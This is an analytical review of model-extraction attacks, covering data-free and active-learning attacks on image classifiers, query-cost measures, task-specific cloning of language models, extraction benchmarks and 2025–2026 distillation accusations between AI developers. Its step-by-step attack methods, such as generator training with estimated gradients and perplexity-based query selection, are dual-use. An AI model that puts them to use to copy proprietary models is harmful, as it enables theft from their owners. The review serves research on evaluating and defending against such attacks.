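Most of the scheme's 24 cases have few papers. Oliynyk and colleagues found none for a quarter of the cases and at most one for a third of them. The most studied case is an attacker who has unrelated data, sees only labels and uses a different architecture. It has at most 11 of the 47 papers, and two of those 11 don't make the architecture clear. The scheme treats attacks as comparable only within a case, so most published attacks have few others to compare with. Nobody has tested an attacker who sees explanations and has either problem-domain or unrelated data.

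Problem-domain data are the least studied kind. Of the 44 papers listed in the March study, 18% used them, compared with 27% for artificial, 33% for original and 49% for unrelated data (some papers used more than one kind). Among the CIFAR-10 attacks the study compares, no earlier one used problem-domain data with fewer than 40,000 queries. Yet problem-domain data may be the most practical choice for attacking image classifiers. Anyone who knows that a service identifies birds can search for pictures of birds, but few people can get the owner's collection. There is also little reason to send unrelated pictures when pictures of birds are available.

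Researchers reasonably prefer to study weaker attackers, because an attack that requires less knowledge threatens more models. But Oliynyk and colleagues point out that stronger attackers are more useful for testing defences, since they represent the worst case for a model's owner.

The choice of targets is just as narrow. Of the 47 papers, 38 attack a CIFAR-10 classifier and 21 attack one trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Only eight use CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Results on easy tasks don't always carry over to harder ones. For example, an attack by Milli and colleagues that sends random noise works on MNIST classifiers but not on CIFAR-10 ones. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes each, whereas the two largest losses from hiding scores in Atli and colleagues' experiment were on tasks with at least 200. The literature may therefore underestimate how much the owner of a model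 with many classes gains by returning only labels. None of the 47 papers attacks newer architectures such as vision transformers.

Many papers also omit details that readers need to interpret the results. Only seven of the 47 report whether the target started from pre-trained weights, and only 18 report this for the substitute. In Atli and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment, the substitute's accuracy differed by 40 points depending on whether the target started from pre-trained weights.

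## Query budgets and how the cost of an attack is counted

In their August 2025 paper, Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the query budget, which is the maximum allowed, from the number of queries an attack needs to work. Researchers who use 20 million queries on an attack, for example, may not have needed them all. In practice, the attacker's money, a service's daily limit or a monitor that blocks suspicious customers would set the budget, but in most papers the experimenters choose it.

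The gap between the two can be large. The March 2025 study by Oliynyk and colleagues lists a label-only attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 73.10% accuracy with 1.6 million queries and 73.81% with 17.6 million. The extra 16 million queries raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The number needed also depends on how good a copy the attacker wants. MEGEX, a data-free attack that uses explanations, reached 92.3% with 20 million queries, 90.4% with 10 million and 72.1% with 1 million.

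Researchers can also undercount queries. Attackers often use a validation set to choose settings for the substitute model, and they may need the target model to label it. In August, Oliynyk and colleagues recommended counting those queries in the budget. Their own March study appears to leave them out. The attacker in that study had 5,000 validation images in addition to the 1,000 to 45,000 used for training, and the study reports fidelity on the validation images, which requires the target's labels. Under the August recommendation, the 1,000-query attack would count as 6,000 queries.

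### Four ways to count

The usual measure of an attack's cost is the total number of queries, but this ignores how hard the target is to copy. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues therefore also divided the number of queries by the number of parameters in the target. In 2025, they preferred to divide it by the number of examples in the target's training set. Cost can also be measured in money.

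These measures can give very different impressions of the same attack. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 20 million queries and no images of their own. The target was a ResNet-34, which has about 21 million parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images:

$$\frac{20{,}000{,}000}{21{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.95 \text{ per parameter} \qquad \frac{20{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000} = 400 \text{ per training image}$$

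Truong and colleagues used 0.95 queries per parameter, which is a lot for an attack that trains a substitute. Knockoff Nets used about 0.003. Attacks that calculate a model's parameters need more, at one query per parameter for a logistic regression and at least 12 for a ReLU network. But those attacks obtain the parameters themselves, whereas Truong and colleagues obtained a substitute that was 88.1% accurate, compared with the target's 95.5%.

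Dividing queries by parameters also makes an attack look more efficient if the owner happened to choose a large network. The 2023 survey justifies the measure by saying that larger models generally take more queries to steal. That is true of attacks that solve for each weight, but the evidence for substitute training is weaker. In the March study, a ResNet-18 substitute trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 89.95% fidelity to SimpleNet, which has 5 million parameters, and 91.01% to a ResNet-34 with 21 million. The larger model was no harder to copy, yet the attack on it used about a quarter as many queries per parameter. By contrast, a standard ResNet-20 has about 270,000 parameters, so 20 million queries against one would be about 74 per parameter.

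The second figure looks high because it compares the number of labels the attacker collected with the number the owner used. The owner needed 50,000 labelled images to train a model with 95.5% accuracy, while the attacker collected 400 times as many labels and got a worse model.

Oliynyk and colleagues infer from such figures that a data-free attacker needs at least 100 queries to make up for what the target learned from one training image. This is a rough guide, because training images contain overlapping information. In the March study, 1,000 original images, or 2% of the training set, were enough for a pre-trained substitute to reach 82.31% accuracy. The measure also undercounts the owner's data if the target started from pre-trained weights, since it leaves out the pre-training images.

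Money is easier to interpret. At Google's 2016 minimum of 50 cents per 1,000, 20 million queries would cost $10,000. An attacker who relied on a free allowance of 1,000 queries a day would need almost 55 years. The table applies the same price to four attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, using estimated parameter counts:

| Attacker's images | Queries | Per parameter | Per training image | Price | Substitute's accuracy |
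|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same classes, another source (March study) | 45,000 | 0.002 | 0.9 | $22.50 | 89.43% |
| ImageNet photographs (Atli and colleagues) | 100,000 | 0.005 | 2 | $50 | 88.2% |
| Unrelated photographs (Copycat CNN) | 3.4 million | 0.025 | 68 | $1,700 | 94.0% |
| No real images (Truong and colleagues) | 20 million | 0.95 | 400 | $10,000 | 88.1% |

Atli and colleagues used 100,000 ImageNet photographs and a pre-trained substitute to match the accuracy that Truong and colleagues got from 20 million generated images. The prices cover only queries, but an attacker also has to collect or generate images, find a suitable architecture and train the substitute. Oliynyk and colleagues know of no good way to estimate the full cost of creating a model, so it is hard to tell when stealing one is cheaper than building one.

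### Getting more from each query

Attackers can reduce the number of queries by choosing them carefully. ActiveThief, an attack by Pal and colleagues, uses active learning. The attacker sends a small starting set, trains a first substitute on the answers and uses it to pick the next images from a large unlabelled collection, then repeats the process. One way to pick is by uncertainty, which the attacker can measure by the entropy of the substitute's probabilities:

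$$H(x) = -\sum_{k} \hat f(x)_k \ln \hat f(x)_k$$

If the substitute gives an image a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog, the entropy is 0.69. For a second image at 95% and 5%, the entropy is 0.20, so the attacker sends the first image. Pal and colleagues also tried choosing images that differ from those already sent, and images whose label changes after a very small alteration.

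According to the 2023 survey, ActiveThief's substitutes for image classifiers reached between 64.2% and 95.8% fidelity with 10,000 queries, depending on the task, and between 84.99% and 98.54% with 120,000. These figures show the effect of a larger budget but don't isolate the effect of choosing queries well, which the March study tested with a modified version of ActiveThief's selection method. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, 10,000 chosen artificial images gave 78.51% accuracy, while 45,000 random ones gave 77.10%. The result was similar for the pre-trained ResNet-34, but for SimpleNet the 45,000 random images did better. The attacker still had to generate all 45,000 images before choosing among them, so active learning reduced the number of queries but not the number of images generated.

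The Knockoff Nets attacker uses reinforcement learning instead, grouping photographs by subject and sending more from the subjects whose earlier photographs produced useful answers. QUDA, a 2023 attack described in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, combines reinforcement learning with an image generator. The March study lists one data-free attack that uses reinforcement learning, evidently QUDA. It took 100,000 queries, or two per training image, and reached 70.30% accuracy against a target with 81.74%. (The same study says that no earlier work on artificial data had optimised its queries, which this entry in its own table contradicts.)

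"Data augmentation" covers two methods, and only one avoids extra queries. Shi and colleagues sent 100 queries, trained a generator on the answers and used its output as further training data for their substitutes, which reached 69.2–72.6% fidelity. In Papernot and colleagues' method, every altered image requires a query. The alteration is meant to make the query more informative by moving the image closer to a class boundary.

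This second method works well in some settings and badly in others. FeatureFool, a 2020 attack by Yu and colleagues, combined altered images with active learning and reached 76.05% accuracy with only 2,150 queries, compared with the target's 77.93%. But Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) found in *MAZE* that Papernot and colleagues' method produced copies with 13% of the target's accuracy on traffic signs and 18% on house numbers. In the March study, altering artificial images lowered accuracy for all three targets at a budget of 1,000 queries. At 10,000 queries, it raised accuracy for one target and lowered it for the other two.

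### Replacing data with queries

An attacker without suitable images can't always use random noise instead. When Kariyappa and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the copy had about a tenth of the target's accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Unrelated images can fail too. Truong and colleagues used three other datasets to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. CIFAR-100, which comes from the same larger collection of photographs as CIFAR-10, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. House numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%. When the target's task was reading house numbers, which is easier, completely random inputs gave a copy with over 84% accuracy.

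MAZE and Truong and colleagues' attack, known as DFME, both replace the missing images with a generator, a neural network that the attacker trains during the attack:

1. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $x = G(z)$.
2. The attacker sends $x$ to the target and compares its answer with the substitute's.
3. The attacker adjusts the substitute to reduce the disagreement.
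4. The attacker adjusts the generator to increase the disagreement, so that it produces images on which the substitute still has something to learn.

The attacker repeats these steps many times. The substitute and the generator are opponents in a game over the same quantity, the disagreement $L$:

$$\min_{\hat f}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L\big(f(G(z)),\, \hat f(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Adjusting the generator is the difficult part, because the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes with each of the generator's parameters, and this depends partly on the target's internals. Estimating this separately for millions of parameters would take far too many queries. Both attacks instead estimate how the disagreement changes with the image, which has only 3,072 values for CIFAR-10. The attacker owns the generator, so they can calculate the rest without queries.

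Even 3,072 values would take 3,073 queries per image if the attacker changed them one at a time. Truong and colleagues instead nudge the whole image by a small step $\varepsilon$ in $m$ random directions $u_i$ and combine the results, where $d$ is the number of values in the image:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{d}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + \varepsilon u_i) - L(x)}{\varepsilon}\, u_i$$

Adjusting the generator using $m$ directions takes $m + 1$ queries. Suppose the attacker uses ten directions and adjusts the substitute five times, with one new image each time, between adjustments of the generator. Of every 16 queries, 11 then go to training the generator and only five directly to training the substitute. With one direction, two queries go to the generator for every five that go to the substitute. Truong and colleagues found that rough estimates were good enough to train the generator, so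 the attacker can save queries by using fewer directions.

The two attacks measure disagreement differently. MAZE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_k f(x)_k \ln \frac{f(x)_k}{\hat f(x)_k}$$

The divergence shrinks quickly as the models become more alike. With two classes, if the target gives each a probability of 0.5 and the substitute gives one of them 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02. If the substitute gives 0.49 instead, it is about 0.0002. The gap is ten times smaller but the divergence is 100 times smaller, which leaves the generator with almost nothing to learn from. Truong and colleagues instead recover the target's logits from its probabilities and add up the absolute differences from the substitute's logits. This measure shrinks only in proportion to the gap, and in their experiments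 it gave more accurate copies.

DFME reached 99% of the target's accuracy on house-number images with 2 million queries and 92% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million. These query counts are budgets set in advance, and the algorithm runs until it has used the whole budget, so they don't measure how many queries the attack needed. MAZE reached 91–99% of the target's accuracy on four datasets with 5 to 30 million queries.

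A few real images can replace many of these queries. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker 100 of the target's training images, the number of queries fell by a factor of 2 to 24 and the copies reached 97–100% of the target's accuracy.

### How far later attacks have cut the cost

An attacker can save queries by not estimating the target's gradients. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes several attacks that do this by giving the generator a different objective. DisGUIDE, for instance, trains the generator to make the outputs of the attacker's own copies diverge. Because the attacker owns these copies, they can calculate the effect of each change exactly. DFHL-RS saves queries by reusing generated images that lie near class boundaries.

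The table shows some of the results that the March study collected for CIFAR-10, together with its own:

| Data-free attack | Target returns | Queries | Per training image | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Scores | 20 million | 400 | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| A later generator attack | Scores | 8 million | 160 | 95.5% | 91.24% |
| Another later generator attack | Labels | 8 million | 160 | 95.54% | 87.93% |
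| QUDA | Scores | 100,000 | 2 | 81.74% | 70.30% |
| Stable Diffusion and active learning | Labels | 10,000 | 0.2 | 93.61% | 78.51% |

Better objectives therefore cut the number of queries by a factor of about 2.5 while improving the copy. Using a ready-made generator produced the much larger drop, to 10,000 queries. With that many, the March study's attack roughly matched an earlier label-only attack that reached 78.72% with 20 million queries, 2,000 times as many. But it was more than nine points below the best label-only result in the table.

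Sending more artificial images did not close that gap. With active learning, accuracy rose only from 78.51% at 10,000 queries to 78.91% at 20,000. Using all 45,000 images gave 77.10%, and altered images raised that only to 77.96%. A fixed collection of Stable Diffusion images may differ too much from CIFAR-10. Attackers who train a generator during the attack send millions of queries, but they can keep adjusting it to produce images that expose the substitute's errors.

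Other recent work also uses pre-trained generators. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker sends each Stable Diffusion image to the target once, keeps the label and trains the substitute without further queries. *DiMEx* (2026) criticises DFME for a "cold start", in which the attacker wastes many queries on noise before the generator learns to make useful images. The DiMEx attack searches among the images that a diffusion model can produce, so it doesn't start with an untrained generator.

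These savings come partly from work that the query count leaves out. The 2025 attack generates images of 512 by 512 pixels and runs the diffusion model for 50 steps on each, although CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32. It also relies on a diffusion model that someone else trained. Such an attack would probably save much less on images that public generators produce poorly, such as an unusual kind of medical scan.

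### Budgets in the 47 image-classifier papers

In August, Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers into four bands by the largest number of queries used: below 10,000, from 10,000 to 100,000, from 100,000 to 1 million, and above 1 million. (The paper's text starts the third band at 10,000, which would overlap with the second, but the caption of its table starts it at 100,000.)

Oliynyk and colleagues counted individual experiments, so a paper that attacks several targets appears more than once. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, with many between 10,000 and 50,000. Very few used between 50,000 and 100,000 or between 500,000 and 1 million. Many of the experiments on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers used more than 1 million queries, which Oliynyk and colleagues traced to data-free attacks.

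The cluster of query budgets below 50,000 probably reflects the size of public datasets more than how many queries real attackers could make. An attacker who sends real images is limited by the size of the dataset, while a generator can produce new images indefinitely. The March study's limit of 45,000, for example, was the number of CIFAR-10 training images left after the researchers set some aside for validation. Most of the experiments in the August paper used between 0.01 and 1 query per training example.

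Oliynyk and colleagues report that data-free attacks with millions of queries use at least 100 queries per training example. This can't hold for every such attack, because DFME used 2 million queries against a model trained on images of house numbers, which would be about 27 per image if the model learned from the standard training set of 73,257.

Only a small fraction of the papers tested attacks with fewer than 1,000 queries, and attacks with fewer than 100 targeted only models trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Many real attackers may be limited to budgets this small. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed AI systems by Grosse and colleagues, in which outsiders usually could not query the model at all. Unlimited queries were the second most common answer, but some systems allowed fewer than 1,000 or fewer than 100. A monitor could also cut off a suspicious customer after about 100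 queries.

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that data-free attacks needing millions of queries don't currently look like a practical threat to models that perform complex tasks. That seems right for attackers who train a generator from scratch, but their own March attack needed far fewer queries. With active learning and 1,000 queries, not counting any used for validation, it reached 68.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

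## Cloning one task of a larger model on a limited budget

Task-specific cloning means copying one ability of a model rather than its whole behaviour. A thousand queries are far too few to copy everything a large language model can do, but an attacker may want only a small part of it. For example, an insurer might only want a model that sorts claims as well as the target model does.

In Jagielski and colleagues' terms, this is fidelity extraction in which the attacker tries to maximise agreement with the target only on inputs that belong to the chosen task $T$. An attacker who cares more about right answers would maximise accuracy on those inputs instead. In both cases, the substitute's behaviour on other inputs doesn't matter. *PRADA* (2018), by Juuti and colleagues, had already allowed for an attacker who wants to reproduce predictions only on a relevant subset of inputs, such as digit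 images when attacking a digit classifier. But that subset covers everything the classifier is for, whereas sorting insurance claims is a tiny part of what a language model is for.

### Good on the task, poor elsewhere

Suppose the chosen task makes up a share $p$ of the inputs that people send to the target. The substitute's overall fidelity is then

$$F = p\,F_T + (1-p)\,F_{\text{other}}$$

If the task makes up 5% of the inputs, and the substitute agrees with the target on 95% of those inputs and 20% of the rest, overall fidelity is about 24%. The attack would look like a failure, even though the attacker has almost exactly what they wanted. Conversely, a substitute with 80% overall fidelity might agree with the target on only 20% of the inputs that matter to the attacker.

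Equal effectiveness, the goal of making a copy as accurate as the target, has a similar problem. In August 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues suggested how to extend their measures beyond image classifiers, and described accuracy as performance on the task the target was trained for. This description suits a bird classifier, which has one task, but a language model is trained to predict the next word and then used for thousands of tasks, so its accuracy can be compared with a copy's only once a task is specified.

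Overall fidelity, meaning how often a substitute model agrees with its target across all the target's tasks, is undefined when the substitute can perform only one of them. For example, an insurer might need only a small classifier that reads a claim and returns one of five categories. That classifier's agreement with the larger model can be measured only on sorting claims. The goal taxonomies still apply to such an attack, but only if each goal specifies a task and a set of test inputs.

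### What the surveys say about partial stealing

Oliynyk and colleagues include partial cloning in their definition of model stealing and list it among their open research questions. They point out that when an attacker wants only one behaviour, some of the original data becomes irrelevant, the substitute needs an architecture that suits the chosen task, and researchers should test it only on data from that task.

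Okada and colleagues trained substitutes to copy an image classifier on only some of its classes. With the same query budget, these substitutes scored higher than substitutes that copied every class. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude from this that partial stealing can be easier and therefore potentially more dangerous. They leave open whether it is always a threat and whether the defences against full copying also work against it.

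The partial copy's higher score is partly to be expected. An attacker with 10,000 queries can use 1,000 on each of ten classes, or 5,000 on each of two. Choosing between two classes is also easier than choosing among ten, since a random guess is right half the time instead of a tenth of the time. To separate these effects, researchers could test both substitutes on images from the same two classes and make the full copy choose between only those two. If the partial copy still did better, the extra queries per class would be the likely reason.

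The danger of an attack depends on what the copied part is worth, so an easier attack isn't necessarily more dangerous. Two classes of a bird classifier may be worth little to anyone, but an insurer that copied only claim sorting might cancel its subscription to the target model.

The June 2025 language-model survey by Zhao and colleagues has a class called "targeted functionality extraction", which sounds like task-specific cloning. They describe it as the use of specific prompts to obtain particular behaviours or capabilities, often narrow ones. However, most of their examples are of attackers who use queries efficiently, which an attacker can do while copying all of a model's capabilities. They list one attack, by Krishna and colleagues, under both general and targeted extraction. They list Model Leeching only under general extraction, although Birch and colleagues used it to copy question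 answering.

Zhao and colleagues don't list task-specific cloning as a research gap. They come closest when they write that most attacks target isolated aspects of a model, but they count this as a limitation of the attacks and recommend combining several techniques. In their general survey of August 2025, they use "task-specific attacks" for attacks on particular kinds of vision model, such as object detectors and image generators. These attacks copy a specialised model, not one ability of a general model. The survey's future directions include adaptive attacks, formal guarantees and common benchmarks, but not the cloning of single tasks.

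### From one-task services to general models

In 2020, Krishna and colleagues copied services based on BERT, an early language model that developers trained further for one job at a time. Each service did only one job, so the question of copying just one of its tasks hardly arose. According to Zhao and colleagues, Krishna and colleagues needed only query access to make copies that performed competitively.

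When attackers began to target general-purpose chatbots, they had to decide which ability to copy, write prompts that elicited it and turn the chatbot's replies into training data. Birch and colleagues (2023) presented Model Leeching as an attack on large language models, and Li and colleagues studied the extraction of specialised coding abilities.

Attempts to copy a chatbot more broadly gave worse results. Oliynyk and colleagues cite Gudibande and colleagues, who trained open language models to imitate ChatGPT. The imitations picked up ChatGPT's style but were much less reliable on facts, so someone who judges a copy by its style may overrate it. The result also makes a narrow attack look more sensible.

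### Six attacks with 1,000 queries each

The benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* makes it possible to compare attacks task by task. The target is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and every substitute starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same developer, Meta. The attacker sees only text. Each attack gets 1,000 queries, from or based on a pool that mixes real users' requests with questions from eleven public datasets on mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. The attacks differ in how they choose questions or use the answers:

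- SeqKD trains the substitute directly on the target's answers.
- Model Leeching puts questions into prompt templates, extracts the answer from each reply and trains on that.
- QEDKS starts with a few questions and adds more through templates and follow-up questions.
- LoRD trains on comparisons between the target's answers and answers sampled from the current substitute.
- SODA pairs the target's answers with the substitute's own and trains the substitute to prefer the target's.
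- GAD trains the substitute together with a second network that tries to tell the two models' answers apart.

The researchers tested the substitutes on new questions from six tasks. The table shows three of these tasks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and WinoGrande (sentences where the model must choose which of two things a word refers to). The last column shows how similar the substitute's replies were to the target's on a separate set of open-ended prompts.

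| Attack | MMLU | GSM8K | WinoGrande | Average of six tasks | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 58.64% | 84.84% | 67.25% | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | 63.35% | 77.48% | 65.35% | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| LoRD | 46.40% | 84.46% | 64.56% | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| SODA | 58.47% | 85.06% | 66.93% | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| GAD | 35.10% | 86.05% | 68.27% | 55.80% | 0.148 |
| QEDKS | 58.52% | 84.08% | 61.01% | 59.10% | 0.349 |

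Model Leeching is the clearest example of a copy that does well on tasks but doesn't otherwise resemble the target. Its average accuracy is within 0.07 percentage points of the best, but its similarity score is less than a quarter of SeqKD's. The low similarity would not matter to an attacker who only wants exam answers. The researchers attribute it to Model Leeching keeping the answer and discarding the rest of the reply, so the substitute learns to solve problems without learning to write like the target.

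An attack's average score also doesn't show which tasks it suits. GAD has the lowest average of the six attacks but the highest scores on GSM8K and WinoGrande, so an attacker interested only in school mathematics might choose it. It would be a poor choice for exam questions, because it reached only 35.10% on MMLU, where random guessing among four options scores 25%.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* reports two average accuracies for SeqKD with 1,000 unprotected answers: 61.10% in the table and 58.29% as the baseline for another experiment. If both experiments used the same pair of models, as the paper says, a gap of two or three points between attacks in the table could come from chance or from minor differences in set-up.

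The attackers in the benchmark don't concentrate on one task, so it isn't quite a test of task-specific cloning. If they spread 1,000 queries evenly over the twelve sources in the pool, each source would get about 83. An attacker who wanted only mathematics could use all 1,000 on mathematics, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much better that would work.

More queries did not reliably improve the copies. When the researchers repeated four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries, SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same and SODA's rose slightly, while the accuracy of Model Leeching and QEDKS fell. With 10,000 queries, the similarity scores of SeqKD and SODA dropped sharply, and their output became more repetitive. In the image-classifier experiments, by contrast, larger budgets usually made better copies.

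### Choosing questions in medicine, finance and law

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, study an attacker who wants a model for one professional field. The target is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the substitute again starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The budgets range from 100 to 2,000 queries. The test questions come from two medical datasets, two datasets on financial reports and one on court decisions. They measure success by the substitute's agreement with GPT-4.1 on these questions, and use a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, as a judge.

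The attacker begins with questions about the field, picks out the concepts that GPT-4.1 mentions in its answers and turns them into candidates for the next question. From these, the attacker sends the one about which the substitute is most uncertain. The measure of uncertainty is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens to which the substitute assigns probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i\right)$$

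If the substitute gives every token in one text a probability of 0.5 and every token in another 0.1, their perplexities are 2 and 10, so the attacker prefers the second text. Every ten steps, the attacker groups similar candidates to avoid paying for nearly the same question twice.

This is active learning, as in attacks on image classifiers, but when the attacker wants to clone only one task, the substitute can be very uncertain about things that are useless for that task. Dai and Dong collected 1,500 such concepts for medicine and 1,500 for finance. One example is humoral pathology, the old theory that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes disease. It sounds medical, and a model may know little about it, but learning about it doesn't help with modern exam questions. Dai and Dong report that training on these concepts produced no measurable gain in agreement on the test questions.

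They had selected the concepts by discarding any that improved a trial model's score by more than 0.02. The result therefore shows that many such concepts exist, but not how often an attacker would come across them by accident. Still, a query budget overstates what a careless attacker can learn. Two attackers could each send 1,000 medical questions, and one might learn far less about the task than the other.

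### When do two free-text answers agree?

Fidelity is easy to measure for a classifier because two labels are either the same or different. Two language models almost never write exactly the same paragraph, even when they mean the same thing. Zhao and colleagues suggest several measures for the similarity between a language model and its copy:

- the share of inputs on which the two models give equivalent outputs;
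- how reliably the copy reproduces particular patterns in the target's behaviour;
- how closely the two models' scores on standard tests match;
- how well each model predicts the other's text, measured by perplexity.

These measures can give different results, because two models can have the same test scores but write very differently. Zhao and colleagues also don't say what makes two outputs equivalent. A researcher who requires the same final answer will report a different agreement rate from one who requires the same reasoning.

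The similarity scores in the benchmark come from BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares the meanings of words in context. It represents each token of a reply as a list of numbers, finds the most similar token in the other reply and averages these similarities in both directions. Matching the tokens of the substitute's reply gives the precision $P$, and matching those of the target's reply gives the recall $R$. The combined score is then rescaled so that unrelated texts get about zero:

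$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \qquad\qquad F_{\text{rescaled}} = \frac{F_1 - b}{1 - b}$$

Here $b$ is the typical score of two unrelated texts. If $b$ were 0.85, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.33. So SeqKD's 0.337 doesn't mean the substitute agreed with the target on a third of the prompts.

BERTScore can misjudge whether two answers agree. "The safe dose is 5 milligrams" and "The safe dose is 50 milligrams" can get a high score because they share almost every word, even though the difference could kill a patient. "B" and a long explanation that ends with "so the answer is B" give the same answer to an exam question, but would probably get a low score.

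An experiment in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* shows how strongly the similarity score depends on wording. The attackers trained substitutes on answers that carried a hidden statistical mark, and in one version they first used a program to paraphrase the answers. For one kind of mark, paraphrasing lowered the substitute's similarity score from 0.376 to 0.167, while average accuracy barely changed, from 56.31% to 56.17%. The substitute performed the tasks about equally well but worded its answers less like the target. Someone who treated the score as a measure of fidelity would conclude that paraphrasing had made the copy less than half as faithful.

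Dai and Dong use a language model as judge, which should handle paraphrases better. But the result then depends on what the judge model has learned and how it tends to grade, so agreement rates from studies with different judges aren't directly comparable. For task-specific cloning, it is often simpler to compare only final answers, such as the chosen option or the number at the end of a calculation.

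The term "transferability" can be confusing. In their August survey, Zhao and colleagues define it as an extracted model's ability to do different but related tasks, not as the success of adversarial examples. Measuring this would be useful for a task clone because it shows how far the theft extends beyond the chosen task. But a low score wouldn't mean failure for an attacker who wanted only that task.

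### What the substitute already knew

In early attacks on digit classifiers, the substitute often started with random weights, so all of its ability to recognise digits came from the attack. A substitute based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can already answer exam questions and solve mathematics problems before the attacker sends any queries. Its score after the attack therefore partly reflects Meta's training rather than what it learned from the target.

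Dai and Dong allow for this in their definition of the attacker's advantage:

$$\text{Adv} = U(\hat f_B, T) - U(\hat f_0, T)$$

$U$ is performance on the task, $\hat f_B$ is the substitute after $B$ queries, and $\hat f_0$ is the same model before the attack. If the model scored 62% before the attack and 72% after it, the advantage is 10 percentage points.

The main comparison in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* omits the untrained model's score, so readers can't calculate this advantage for the six attacks. The budget experiment suggests it may be small. The accuracy of SeqKD's substitute hardly changed when it saw 10,000 answers instead of 100, but should have risen if the substitute were learning these tasks mainly from the target. The result is easier to explain if the substitute already had most of the ability, or gained what it could from the first hundred answers.

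Subtracting the starting score still overstates the target's contribution. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the type of question, which any set of correct answers would provide. A better comparison would include another copy of the starting model, trained on the same questions with answers from another source. If this second copy scores 70%, then 8 of the 10 points the attacker gained would have been available without the target, and only 2 depend on the target's answers.

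This baseline would often take little extra work. Many of the benchmark's questions come from public datasets with reference answers, which the researchers deliberately left out of the attack. They could train one more substitute on those answers. If it did as well as the others, the attacker would have had no reason to query the target for these tasks. Results on public test questions may therefore be weak evidence about the cases that should worry an owner most, where nobody has published answers and the target has learned something that other models haven't. For those tasks, the comparison could use answers from a freely available model instead.

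Agreement with the target also needs a baseline. If GPT-4.1 answered 90% of a set of exam questions correctly and an unrelated model answered 70% correctly, the two would agree on between 60% and 80% of the questions because both are often right. An agreement rate of 75% would therefore not be evidence of copying. Unusual mistakes would be stronger evidence that a language model's substitute had learned from the target, if the substitute shared more of them with the target than an independently trained model did. However, the March 2025 experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that substitutes pick up few of the target's mistakes.

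The choice of models also matters. In the six-attack comparison, Meta made both the target and the substitute, so the two may have produced similar text before the attack. Dai and Dong's target and substitute come from different companies, which is probably closer to a commercial rival's situation.

### Accusations between AI developers

Since 2025, American developers have accused Chinese rivals of cloning on a much larger scale. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed surprisingly well, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI called this an effort to "free-ride" on American research. In the letter, quoted at length in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing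 their data*, OpenAI claimed that Chinese companies used third-party services to get around its access restrictions and had moved beyond collecting the models' written reasoning to combining synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting abilities from its Claude models. Anthropic claimed that the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service. It acknowledged that developers routinely distil their own models, but objected to rivals distilling Claude without permission. It also warned that the resulting models would probably lack Claude's safeguards.

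Further accusations followed in September. The US National Security Agency issued an advisory on the 8th, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. Anthropic extended its own claims to seven laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary of a news report, says Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

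China has publicly rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The reported reply doesn't address the specific accounts or exchanges that Anthropic described. Critics have also pointed out that the American companies are themselves accused of training on books and web pages without permission. Tom's Hardware mentions a press claim that an American developer, Thinking Machines, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

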